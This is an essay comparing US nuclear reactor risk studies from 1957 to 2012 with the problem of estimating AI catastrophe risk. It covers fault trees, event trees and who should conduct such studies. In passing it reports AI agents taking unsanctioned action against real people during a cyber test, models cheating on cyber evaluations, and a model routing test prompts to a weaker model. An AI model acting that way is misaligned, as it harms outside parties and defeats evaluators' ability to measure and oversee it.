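# What reactor risk studies commissioned by US nuclear regulators teach governments that want to quantify AI catastrophe risk

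## Reactor risk studies and the government bodies that now test AI

Between 1957 and 2012, American nuclear authorities commissioned four large studies to estimate how much harm a severe accident at a nuclear power plant could do and, from the 1970s on, how often to expect one. Such accidents had hardly ever happened, so the estimates had to be calculated. Governments that test advanced AI models now face a similar problem, because they want to know how likely a catastrophe is, and how bad it would be, when none has happened yet. They can learn from the reactor studies, which cover half a century of official practice with such questions, including one public retraction.

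The first two studies began under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created after the Second World War to run the country's nuclear programme, including weapons. The AEC both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 because those duties conflicted, according to *WASH-1400*, an official history of the 1975 study (Bartel, 2016). Regulation passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975 and still licenses American reactors. The AEC's double role shaped the studies. Its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor the methods to prove it, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by agency historian Thomas Wellock.

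### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

For most of its life, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors without estimating the probability of accidents. In the late 1940s, an advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller wanted an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, the radius was five miles, and some of the Hanford zones extended beyond the site. Later, designers listed "credible" accidents, such as a large pipe rupture or a loss of outside electricity, and chose safety features to deal with each. They left out events they considered possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike.

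In 1953 the statistics director of General Electric's Hanford operation proposed instead that analysts treat a disaster as the end of a "chain of events", a run of small malfunctions and mistakes. They could study each link separately and then combine the results into a probability for the whole chain. Within eight months the company found that it could not get realistic figures this way. Bartel explains that the staff could not imagine every path to failure, the failure records did not suit the calculation, and the statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

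Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) puts that proposal into practice. It breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability, and combines them to estimate how often the accident would happen and how much harm it would do. It relies mainly on two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts from one initiating event and follows each safety system's success or failure to an outcome. In a made-up example, a plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 per reactor-year. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so a hundred reactors running for twenty years make 2,000 reactor-years.) Emergency generators should then start, but they fail to deliver power one time in a thousand. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can still cool the core, but it fails one time in twenty.

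| Emergency power | Steam-driven pump | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0999 | core safe |
| fails | works | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.95 | 0.000095 | core safe |
| fails | fails | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.000005 | core melts |

The last row comes to five core melts per million reactor-years. A real study repeats the exercise for every initiating event the analysts can think of and adds up the frequencies of all the rows that end in a melted core. The sum is the core melt frequency, the expected number of core-melting accidents per reactor per year. (Later documents use the term "core damage frequency", which has a slightly different definition.) Further calculations estimate how much radioactive material escapes the plant, where the wind carries it, and how many people live there.

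The figure of one in a thousand for the generators comes from a fault tree, which starts from one failure and works back, through "and" and "or" gates, to the combinations of causes that produce it. For example, a plant might have two generators that each fail to start 2 per cent of the time and draw on the same fuel tank.

```
No emergency power: 0.001
  OR
  |-- AND: generator A fails (0.02)
  |        generator B fails (0.02)      0.02 x 0.02 = 0.0004
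  |
  |-- bad fuel in the shared tank                      0.0006
```

The analyst multiplies at an "and" gate, provided the causes are independent, and adds at an "or" gate, which is accurate enough when the numbers are small. The tank is an example of a common-cause failure, one event that disables several safeguards that were supposed to fail independently. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both break down because of the same bad maintenance. An analyst who forgot the tank would put the failure of emergency power at 0.0004 and the core melt frequency at two per million reactor-years instead of five, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the mistake.

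The tree is needed because core melts are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. If accidents arrive at random with frequency *f*, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is e^(−*fN*). Suppose 2,000 reactor-years pass without a core melt. The highest frequency that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is about 3/*N*, or 0.0015 per reactor-year, which is 300 times the answer from the tree. The accident record alone could not distinguish the imaginary plant from one hundreds of times more dangerous. But the individual failures that lead to a melt are common enough to estimate from data. In the same 2,000 reactor-years, the fleet would lose outside power about 200 times. If operators tested both generators at each plant every month, they would record 48,000 starts and about 960 failures.

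Analysts can get data from common events, but they still have to list the ways in which those events can combine. The problem of completeness is whether that list includes every scenario that contributes materially to the risk. Engineers had borrowed fault trees from the missile and aircraft industries, where the trees proved good at exposing unexpected weak points. But fault trees could give realistic odds of a meltdown only if engineers had enough data and were imaginative enough to find the important sequences, which Wellock calls "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". NASA took up fault trees in the 1960s, but its numbers had large uncertainties, and it was backing away from the method at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting it.

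### The four commissioned studies

In each case one body ordered and paid for the study, and the people who carried it out came partly or wholly from elsewhere.

| Published | Study | Commissioning body | Performing body | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | WASH-740, the "Brookhaven report" | AEC | Brookhaven National Laboratory | How much harm could a major accident at a large reactor do? |
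| 1975 | Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) | AEC, then NRC | AEC staff and contractors, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the AEC | How often would severe accidents happen, and with what harm? |
| 1990 | *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150) | NRC | Sandia and other national laboratories, with NRC staff | How large is the risk at five particular plants, and how uncertain is the estimate? |
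| 2012 | State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses | NRC | NRC staff and Sandia National Laboratories | How would selected severe accidents unfold at two plants, given current knowledge? |

The 1957 study had no method for calculating accident probabilities and could offer only expert judgement about them. The Reactor Safety Study was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant. It reported very low accident probabilities, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in 1979. The 1990 study repeated the analysis with about fifteen more years of data. The 2012 study returned to Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants examined in the Reactor Safety Study, and focused more on the consequences of accidents than on their frequency.

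Researchers who want to quantify AI risk still draw on the 1975 study. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, name it as an inspiration because it showed that one could break a complex failure into observable events and combine them into a numerical estimate. They also see a limit to the comparison, since PRA assumes that analysts can largely specify in advance how a system might fail. That is far easier for pumps and valves than for a general-purpose system that millions of people use for their own purposes.

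### What AI institutes test and publish

Among government bodies, the AI institutes, which test advanced models on behalf of the state, are best placed to commission such a study for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best documented of them. It had studied more than thirty advanced systems by the end of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the methods it uses. Some tests are question sets or hacking puzzles that a computer marks. In others, a model has to write a laboratory protocol, or act as an agent in a simulated computer network, taking many steps without help. Specialists also try to break the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with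 a model than without one. In risk work, uplift means how much using an AI system increases an attacker's chance of success, reach or frequency of attack.

The AI Security Institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. The two have worked together since 2024. The AI Security Institute's publication list includes joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The US government has been less open about its general approach. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott,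 Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that it had decided not to release the framework to the public.

The British list runs from February 2024 to October 2026 and gives a fair idea of what an AI institute produces. It includes evaluations of single models, comparisons of open and closed models, free testing software, and templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. It also includes a report on an incident in the institute's own work, in which AI agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. None of the entries describes an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

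### Why a test result is not a probability of harm

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute put the average success rate of models on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50 per cent, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's minister for AI, cited newer tests by the institute in which the length had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the latest models well ahead of that trend.

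All of these percentages are rates of success at a task, and readers can easily mistake them for estimates of risk. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in half of its attempts, and does just as well against real companies. If criminals use it 40 times a year and one in fifty break-ins causes a serious outage, it causes 40 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.4 outages a year. If they use it 2,000 times and one in ten break-ins causes an outage, it causes 100 a year. The number of outages differs by a factor of 250 even though the test score is the same. Some of those attackers would have got in without the model, so their successes do not count as uplift.

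A capability test helps with one branch of an event tree. It does not measure how often an initiating event occurs, how well the defences hold, or how severe the outcome is. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and they regard benchmark results as better evidence that an ability exists than of how likely it is to be used or what would follow. The institute likewise writes that its Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast", because the tests do not capture everything that determines a capability's effect in the world.

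The scores depend on test conditions even when they are used only to measure capability. In more recent work, the institute found that giving an agent more computing power changes what it can do and how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A risk analyst who wanted to put such a score into a tree would have to give it a wide uncertainty band, which is the range in which the analyst thinks the true value lies.

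Counts of real incidents come closer to what a PRA needs, and a few have started to appear. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a rough frequency, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, it is hard to establish how much of an attack an AI system carried out, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record it.

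### Whether any government has published a number

No numerical probability of AI catastrophe from a government body was known by early December 2026, though one may exist. Officials did publish judgements in words, some of them very serious.

The clearest case is the letter by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published on the day of Burnham's committee appearance. In the passage Burnham read out, the directors said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The quoted passages don't say how likely this is. Neither does the government's announcement of the same day, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which set out plans for a Cabinet committee on AI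 chaired by Burnham, a push for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and new standards from the institute for other countries to discuss. Seven weeks earlier, in Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers had announced planning for major incidents involving AI agents, and they too described the danger without stating its likelihood. The British government is therefore willing to act on a verbal estimate, and a number would matter only if it helped to decide how much to do and which danger to address first.

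The closest US counterpart to the reactor studies is a global catastrophic risk assessment that RAND published in 2024. A 2022 law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the assessment, and they turned to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. It covers AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. If any government has published an estimate of AI catastrophe risk, two likely places to find it are this assessment's treatment of AI and the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government rates the likelihood of many kinds of emergency.

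The published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from researchers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a survey of 272 experts by MIT and the University of Queensland, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put similar questions to experts, practised forecasters and the public. They define catastrophe very differently. The university survey's criteria included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while the forecasting institute asked about the death of over 10 per cent of humanity. California's law on advanced AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Any government that wants a probability will first have to define the event, a problem reactor analysts largely avoided because they could use "core melt".

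### Six choices for a government study

A government that commissions a study of AI catastrophe risk must make at least six decisions, and past reactor risk studies are relevant to all of them.

1. It must decide who carries out the study: its own staff, a laboratory or contractor that it pays, or a mixed team under an outsider, which was the AEC's choice when it recruited Rasmussen from MIT in 1972.
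2. Someone has to review the work, and the government must settle who appoints the reviewers and whether they report before publication or after.
3. Most ministers and journalists will read only the summary, so its author has to choose how much of the uncertainty to carry over from the main text.
4. The study needs some way of handling scenarios that its analysts did not foresee, because an uncertainty band around the listed scenarios does not cover the missing ones.
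5. The commissioning body has to say how often the estimate needs revision and which events, such as the release of a new model, oblige the authors to revise it.
6. Finally, it must fix what authority the numbers have over policy, from a threshold that settles a decision by itself to one piece of evidence that officials weigh with others.

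## The 1957 Brookhaven study, its unpublished revision, and who should carry out a risk study

The first of the four reactor studies grew out of the Price-Anderson Act, an insurance bill that Congress was preparing in the mid-1950s. The bill limited what reactor owners would owe after an accident and committed the government to cover part of the damage. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how large the damage could be, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre on Long Island, to estimate it. The AEC published the study in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its document number.

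Brookhaven assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles upwind of a large city. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling failed, and so did the containment building, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the toll as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds 43,000 injuries, and Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaigners' newsletter, lists up to 150,000 square miles of contaminated land.

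Congress mainly needed to know the size of the largest loss for an insurance bill. Brookhaven had no way to calculate how often such a loss would occur, so the AEC polled experts. The AEC reported an "exceedingly low" probability, around one in a million per reactor-year, and conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give any figure because they thought the probability was unknowable and did not want to suggest otherwise.

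The public therefore had a precise estimate of deaths but only a vague assurance of safety. Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the study an "albatross around our necks".

### The revision of 1964–65

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked whether the study needed updating. Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's reactor research, warned that Brookhaven would have to use the same methods and data, and that the results might be worse because reactors had become larger. Two months later a committee member argued that the results should be favourable because of the containment buildings and safety systems at newer plants, and the AEC went ahead with the update.

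Pittman was right. The worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal. It rose simply because a larger reactor holds more radioactive material.

The AEC then looked for a probability to go with the death toll. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used the short operating record to conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. In a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that upper limit would allow two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Bartel attributes this range to the contractor, while Wellock treats it as a separate piece of work. The upper limit from the first estimate was 200,000 times the highest figure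 in the second. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and by Bartel's account the agency understood that common-cause failures accounted for much of the error.

The AEC told the Joint Committee that the consequences of an accident had grown as reactors got larger, but it did not publish the revision. Bartel gives two reasons for this: the flaws in the work and its likely effect on public opinion. The first reason is weak, because the AEC could have left out the bad probability estimates, and the consequence figures came from the kind of calculation it had been willing to publish in 1957.

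The revision's existence was publicly known, and antinuclear groups asked to see it, but the AEC refused. In 1970 the AEC also refused a request from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but promised an entirely new study, which became the Reactor Safety Study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release the revision. The public then learned about the estimate of 45,000 deaths and that the AEC had withheld it for eight years.

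### How the sponsor's interest affected the work

The AEC's double role gave it a stake in the answer, and Wellock's account of the new study's first year shows how that stake affected the work. Wellock is the NRC's own historian, but he draws on a notebook kept at the time by Tom Murley, an AEC staff member who was helping Rasmussen.

The AEC's general manager hoped that Rasmussen's study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, perhaps the most influential commissioner in the agency's history, wanted no work on consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said at a meeting in January 1973. He dropped his objection to work on consequences that May, after Rasmussen, who had done little fault-tree work by then, gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Ramey also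 added a section comparing reactors with cars, aircraft and other familiar risks, which grew into the executive summary that the NRC disowned in 1979. In September 1973, nearly a year before the draft was ready, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

The draft came out in August 1974 and put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost sixty times the one in a million that the commissioners were used to hearing. The AEC published this unwelcome number, as it had published Brookhaven's unwelcome results in 1957. It did not publish Brookhaven's 1965 revision, whose results were even less welcome. The AEC's interest shows in the argument over scope, the tone of the summary and the decision not to publish the revision, but it is much harder to find in the calculations. A government therefore has to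 do more than hire honest analysts. It also has to give up some control over what they may study and when the results appear, and that is easiest to do before anyone knows the results.

### Laboratories, a professor and agency staff

Brookhaven was independent enough to give its sponsor disappointing results twice, but it had no say over publication. Its analysts could calculate how radioactive material would spread, but they had almost no operating data because very few plants existed.

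The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the Reactor Safety Study because its own credibility was low. Rasmussen, a professor, was only partly an outsider. He had worked for the AEC under contract before, and he served part-time, so Saul Levine, an AEC official, managed the study from day to day. The AEC had earlier assigned the work to a few of its regulatory staff with a budget of about $200,000, but they made no progress because licence applications took up their time. The full study employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. Working inside the agency brought the team closer to people who knew the plants, although Rasmussen needed Murley's help to get them released from overburdened offices. But it also created suspicion, and even with a professor in charge, many in the antinuclear movement believed that the AEC had intended a pronuclear report all along.

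The studies of 1990 and 2012 had a sponsor with less at stake, because the NRC has no duty to promote nuclear power. The separation from promotion was still incomplete, since Sandia and the other national laboratories that took part belong to the Department of Energy, which took over the AEC's promotional work. But a laboratory can keep specialists together between studies. After 1979 Sandia researched human error and fires, two subjects that reviewers thought the 1975 study had handled poorly. As the licensing body, the NRC can also order reactor owners to hand over plant data.

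A government that wants a similar study of AI can assign it to the developers, an AI institute, a national laboratory or contractor, or an independent panel.

### The developers

AI companies know their own systems best. They have each model before anyone else does, they know how its safeguards work, and they can see from usage logs what people try to do with it. At the 22-expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants thought developers should be responsible for producing at least the baseline risk models. External evaluators would then check, challenge or extend those models using their own information.

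The obvious objection is that the companies want to sell the product, and reactor makers showed how much this can distort an estimate. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, asked what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down after an ordinary upset such as a loss of feedwater. Such upsets happened about once a year at each plant, and he estimated that emergency shutdown failed about once in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 reactors, the country could expect one such failure a year. All four American manufacturers replied that the event was not credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who later recruited Rasmussen, called that "nonsense" and complained of "fake probabilities". Specialists in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Epler's estimate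 allowed for common-cause failures such as the manufacturing defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

In the same period, General Electric also correctly argued that the AEC's list of design accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, as the Reactor Safety Study later confirmed. So regulators had good reason to listen to the manufacturers, as long as the regulators had engineers who could recognise a bad number. A developer's baseline model of AI risk would need the same kind of check.

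### An AI institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has no products to sell and has tested more leading models than almost any other outside body. Its staff already know where test results are fragile. The arguments against giving it the study are that it depends on developers for access to their models and that its parent department promotes AI.

The access is voluntary. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by Whittaker, describes the work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported with the British and American institutes in October 2025 as voluntary. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed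 the story but said that it had not verified it. According to the Financial Times, no major model had bypassed the institute in this way before. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Britain's Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Two weeks later, the White House was also involved in withholding models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. On 12 October the British government announced that testing before release would continue. *UK to keep testing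 OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as "very confident" of access to the latest models. Narayan added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An institute that publishes evaluations can still do its work if it misses a test, but a risk study would suffer more. The untested model would be the newest and probably the most capable, so the analysts would have to guess at the capabilities that might have changed their answer. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory, arguing that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". The NRC's power over reactor owners is a precedent for compulsory testing, although Britain would find it hard to enforce such a rule against American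 companies if the US government objected.

The institute has also changed departments. Burnham abolished its original one, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, on his first day in office, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. The government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* of July 2026 moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use more AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth", among other aims. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The arrangement may well make the government more likely to listen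 to safety advice, but it also means that the people who would publish an alarming estimate work for the department that wants officials to adopt AI.

CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to help American business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. The department can also keep models off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary let Anthropic restore trusted cyber defenders' access to its Mythos 5 model, while another model, Fable 5, stayed under restriction (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Elsewhere in the government, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*).

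Neither arrangement is quite the same as the AEC's, since the British institute does not license models and neither government builds the leading ones. But all the AEC needed to withhold the revision in 1965 was control over the document and a reason to dislike it. The Cabinet Office and the Commerce Department could easily be in the same position.

### A national laboratory or contractor

The main reason to choose a laboratory is the record of the reactor studies. A laboratory can also assemble specialists in several fields, hold classified information about weapons and attacks, and keep the team together for the next edition. RAND's 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks is a recent American precedent.

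Brookhaven's experience is the main warning, since whoever pays for a study can usually decide what happens to it. A laboratory would also find it harder to get access to models than an institute with established agreements would. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 when Anthropic first released it, because the model refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. A laboratory with an ordinary customer account would be measuring the safeguards as well as the model, and might not be able to tell which had produced a result.

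Developers can give outside examiners more access, but they then choose the examiners. On 9 September 2026, as news of the Mythos 5.1 decision spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That could produce a better examination than the British testers would have made, but Anthropic would still have chosen its own examiner.

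### An independent panel

A panel of outside scientists would have the strongest claim to impartiality. Participants in the workshop liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares results from models built by separate research groups and gives governments a single account of them. Disagreements between the models show which assumptions matter most.

The same participants also saw problems with using the IPCC as a template for AI. It works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can press for them, and Jackson and colleagues write that its outputs have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of the models. They expect AI companies and their governments to press for low estimates too. A smaller panel of specialists might work faster but would have more trouble winning trust and getting information.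 A panel of this kind also needs several independent risk models to compare, and researchers have only recently begun to build them for AI, so it would suit a second or third study better than the first.

### Dividing the work

The workshop's clearest rule was that one organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. This would directly affect the AI institutes, whose work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 was meant to strengthen the companies' safeguards as well as evaluate them. An institute that has helped to repair a safeguard is badly placed to estimate how often it will fail, because a high estimate would reflect badly on the institute's own work. It could give the two jobs to separate teams, but outsiders would have to trust that the teams were really separate. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. Random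 assignment would at least stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

For incident data, the workshop looked to a body outside both government and industry, modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to give information directly to regulators. Participants also supported tiered disclosure, with general findings made public and detailed scenarios and parameters shared only with trusted technical bodies. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a study describes how to carry out an attack. But a ministry can also call a result sensitive because it dislikes it, and the AEC withheld its revision for eight years without a comparable justification. The commissioning body would therefore have to decide in advance which results will be public, including the overall frequencies and the worst-case losses.

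These are the views of one workshop, and no government has tried the whole arrangement, but they fit the reactor record fairly well. The best choice to carry out a first study is probably a laboratory or contractor with an outside director, a full-time deputy and some staff on loan from the AI institute. The law would require developers to supply baseline models and usage data, because a study that depends on their goodwill could lose its most important evidence whenever they release a new model. The contract should also let the laboratory or contractor publish its findings if the sponsor decides not to.

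## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and how it reached its numbers

The Reactor Safety Study goes back to the liability debate that had produced Brookhaven's death toll estimate. The AEC still had no credible probability for an accident that deadly, and by 1971 this had become a legal problem too. Federal agencies now had to publish statements on the environmental effects of projects they licensed, and the AEC left the worst reactor accidents out of its statements because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million. According to Wellock, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted something better than judgement, and a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards.

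Rasmussen warned Stephen Hanauer of "a significant lack of precision in our final result" when they met in March 1972 to plan the work. The charter that the AEC wrote that August also accepted that some of the results would be imprecise.

### The team and the two plants

The work took three years, about $4 million and 70 person-years, according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). About ten of the participants were AEC employees. Boeing supplied specialists in fault trees, Sandia analysed data and modelled the consequences of accidents, and Science Applications, Inc., a California firm, helped quantify the finished trees. Most of the participants worked together at AEC headquarters.

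The Reactor Safety Study analysed two plants in detail. Surry 1, in Virginia, has a pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a separate circuit that makes steam for the turbine. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, has a boiling-water reactor, in which water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine. The team chose these plants because each was the largest of its type about to start operating.

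It then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected the country to have by about 1980. Rasmussen's team argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk. Surry and Peach Bottom were the 24th and 34th large plants to start operating. Their designs dated from 1966, and the AEC had since tightened its safety requirements.

### From broken pumps to a core melt frequency

The team had planned to use fault trees for nearly all of the analysis. It soon found that they were good for estimating how often a single system fails but poor for tracing an accident from one safety system to the next, so it added event trees to do that. Wellock considers the combination the study's main innovation.

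One sequence at Surry shows how the two fit together. The plant loses its outside electricity about 0.2 times a year. Backup pumps should then keep feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core, but they fail 1.5 times in 10,000. In one case out of five, nobody restores outside power within about an hour, which would still be in time to save the core. The frequency of a melt by this route is therefore

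0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per reactor-year.

The fault tree behind the middle number showed that the backup pumps were almost four times as likely to fail after a power cut as at other times, largely because Surry's two reactors shared one of their emergency diesel generators. When both reactors lost outside power, the shared generator could serve only one of them. An analyst who had looked up a general failure rate for the pumps would have missed this.

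Reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, too little to give failure rates for most components, so the team also used records from coal and oil plants and chemical works. Specialists then raised the rates for equipment that would have to work in the steam and radiation of an accident. The uncertainty range for a rate typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000. The team used a computer to pick a value at random from each range, calculate the system's failure probability from the fault tree, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gave an uncertainty band for that probability.

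The Reactor Safety Study's final estimate of core melt frequency was about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000, a factor of five either way. For 100 reactors, the central estimate implied a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. American plants of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. The estimate implied only 0.01 melts over that period, so the record was far too short to test it.

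The uncertainty band around the study's result was narrower than the ranges around many of its inputs. This is reasonable if the errors in the inputs are independent, because some components will turn out worse than the analysts assumed and others better, so the errors partly cancel. If one mistaken assumption affects many branches of the tree, the errors add up instead, and the band is too narrow.

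To estimate the resulting harm, the team worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. Most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, because the containment would hold back much of the radioactive material or let it escape only into the ground. An accident with ten or more early deaths had a probability of one in 3 million per reactor-year, or about one in 150 melts. The worst case, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year, was 3,300 early deaths. That is close to Brookhaven's 1957 estimate, although the team counted later cancer deaths separately.

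### Three adjacent control rods

In 1977 the NRC appointed a Review Group of seven experts, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found many faults in the study's statistics. They were most annoyed by its calculation of the probability that three given neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to enter the core. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core.

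Tests had shown that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The team had no adequate data on three rods failing together, so it calculated the probability under two assumptions. The first was that each rod fails independently. The second was that 1 per cent of single failures have a cause that disables every rod, a figure for which the team claimed some experimental support. The team treated the two results as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

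| Step | Calculation | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound: independent failures | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |
| Upper bound: 1 per cent of failures take all the rods | 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean, used in the study | √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) | 10⁻⁹ |
| Arithmetic mean, for comparison | (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The arithmetic mean of the same bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. (Lewis and colleagues rounded it up to about 10⁻⁶.) The choice between the two means depends on the distribution that the analyst assumes for the unknown number. The team assumed a log-normal distribution, in which the number's logarithm follows a bell curve. The middle of that curve is halfway between the bounds in powers of ten, so bounds of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ give 10⁻⁹. If the number itself followed a bell curve, the middle would be the arithmetic mean.

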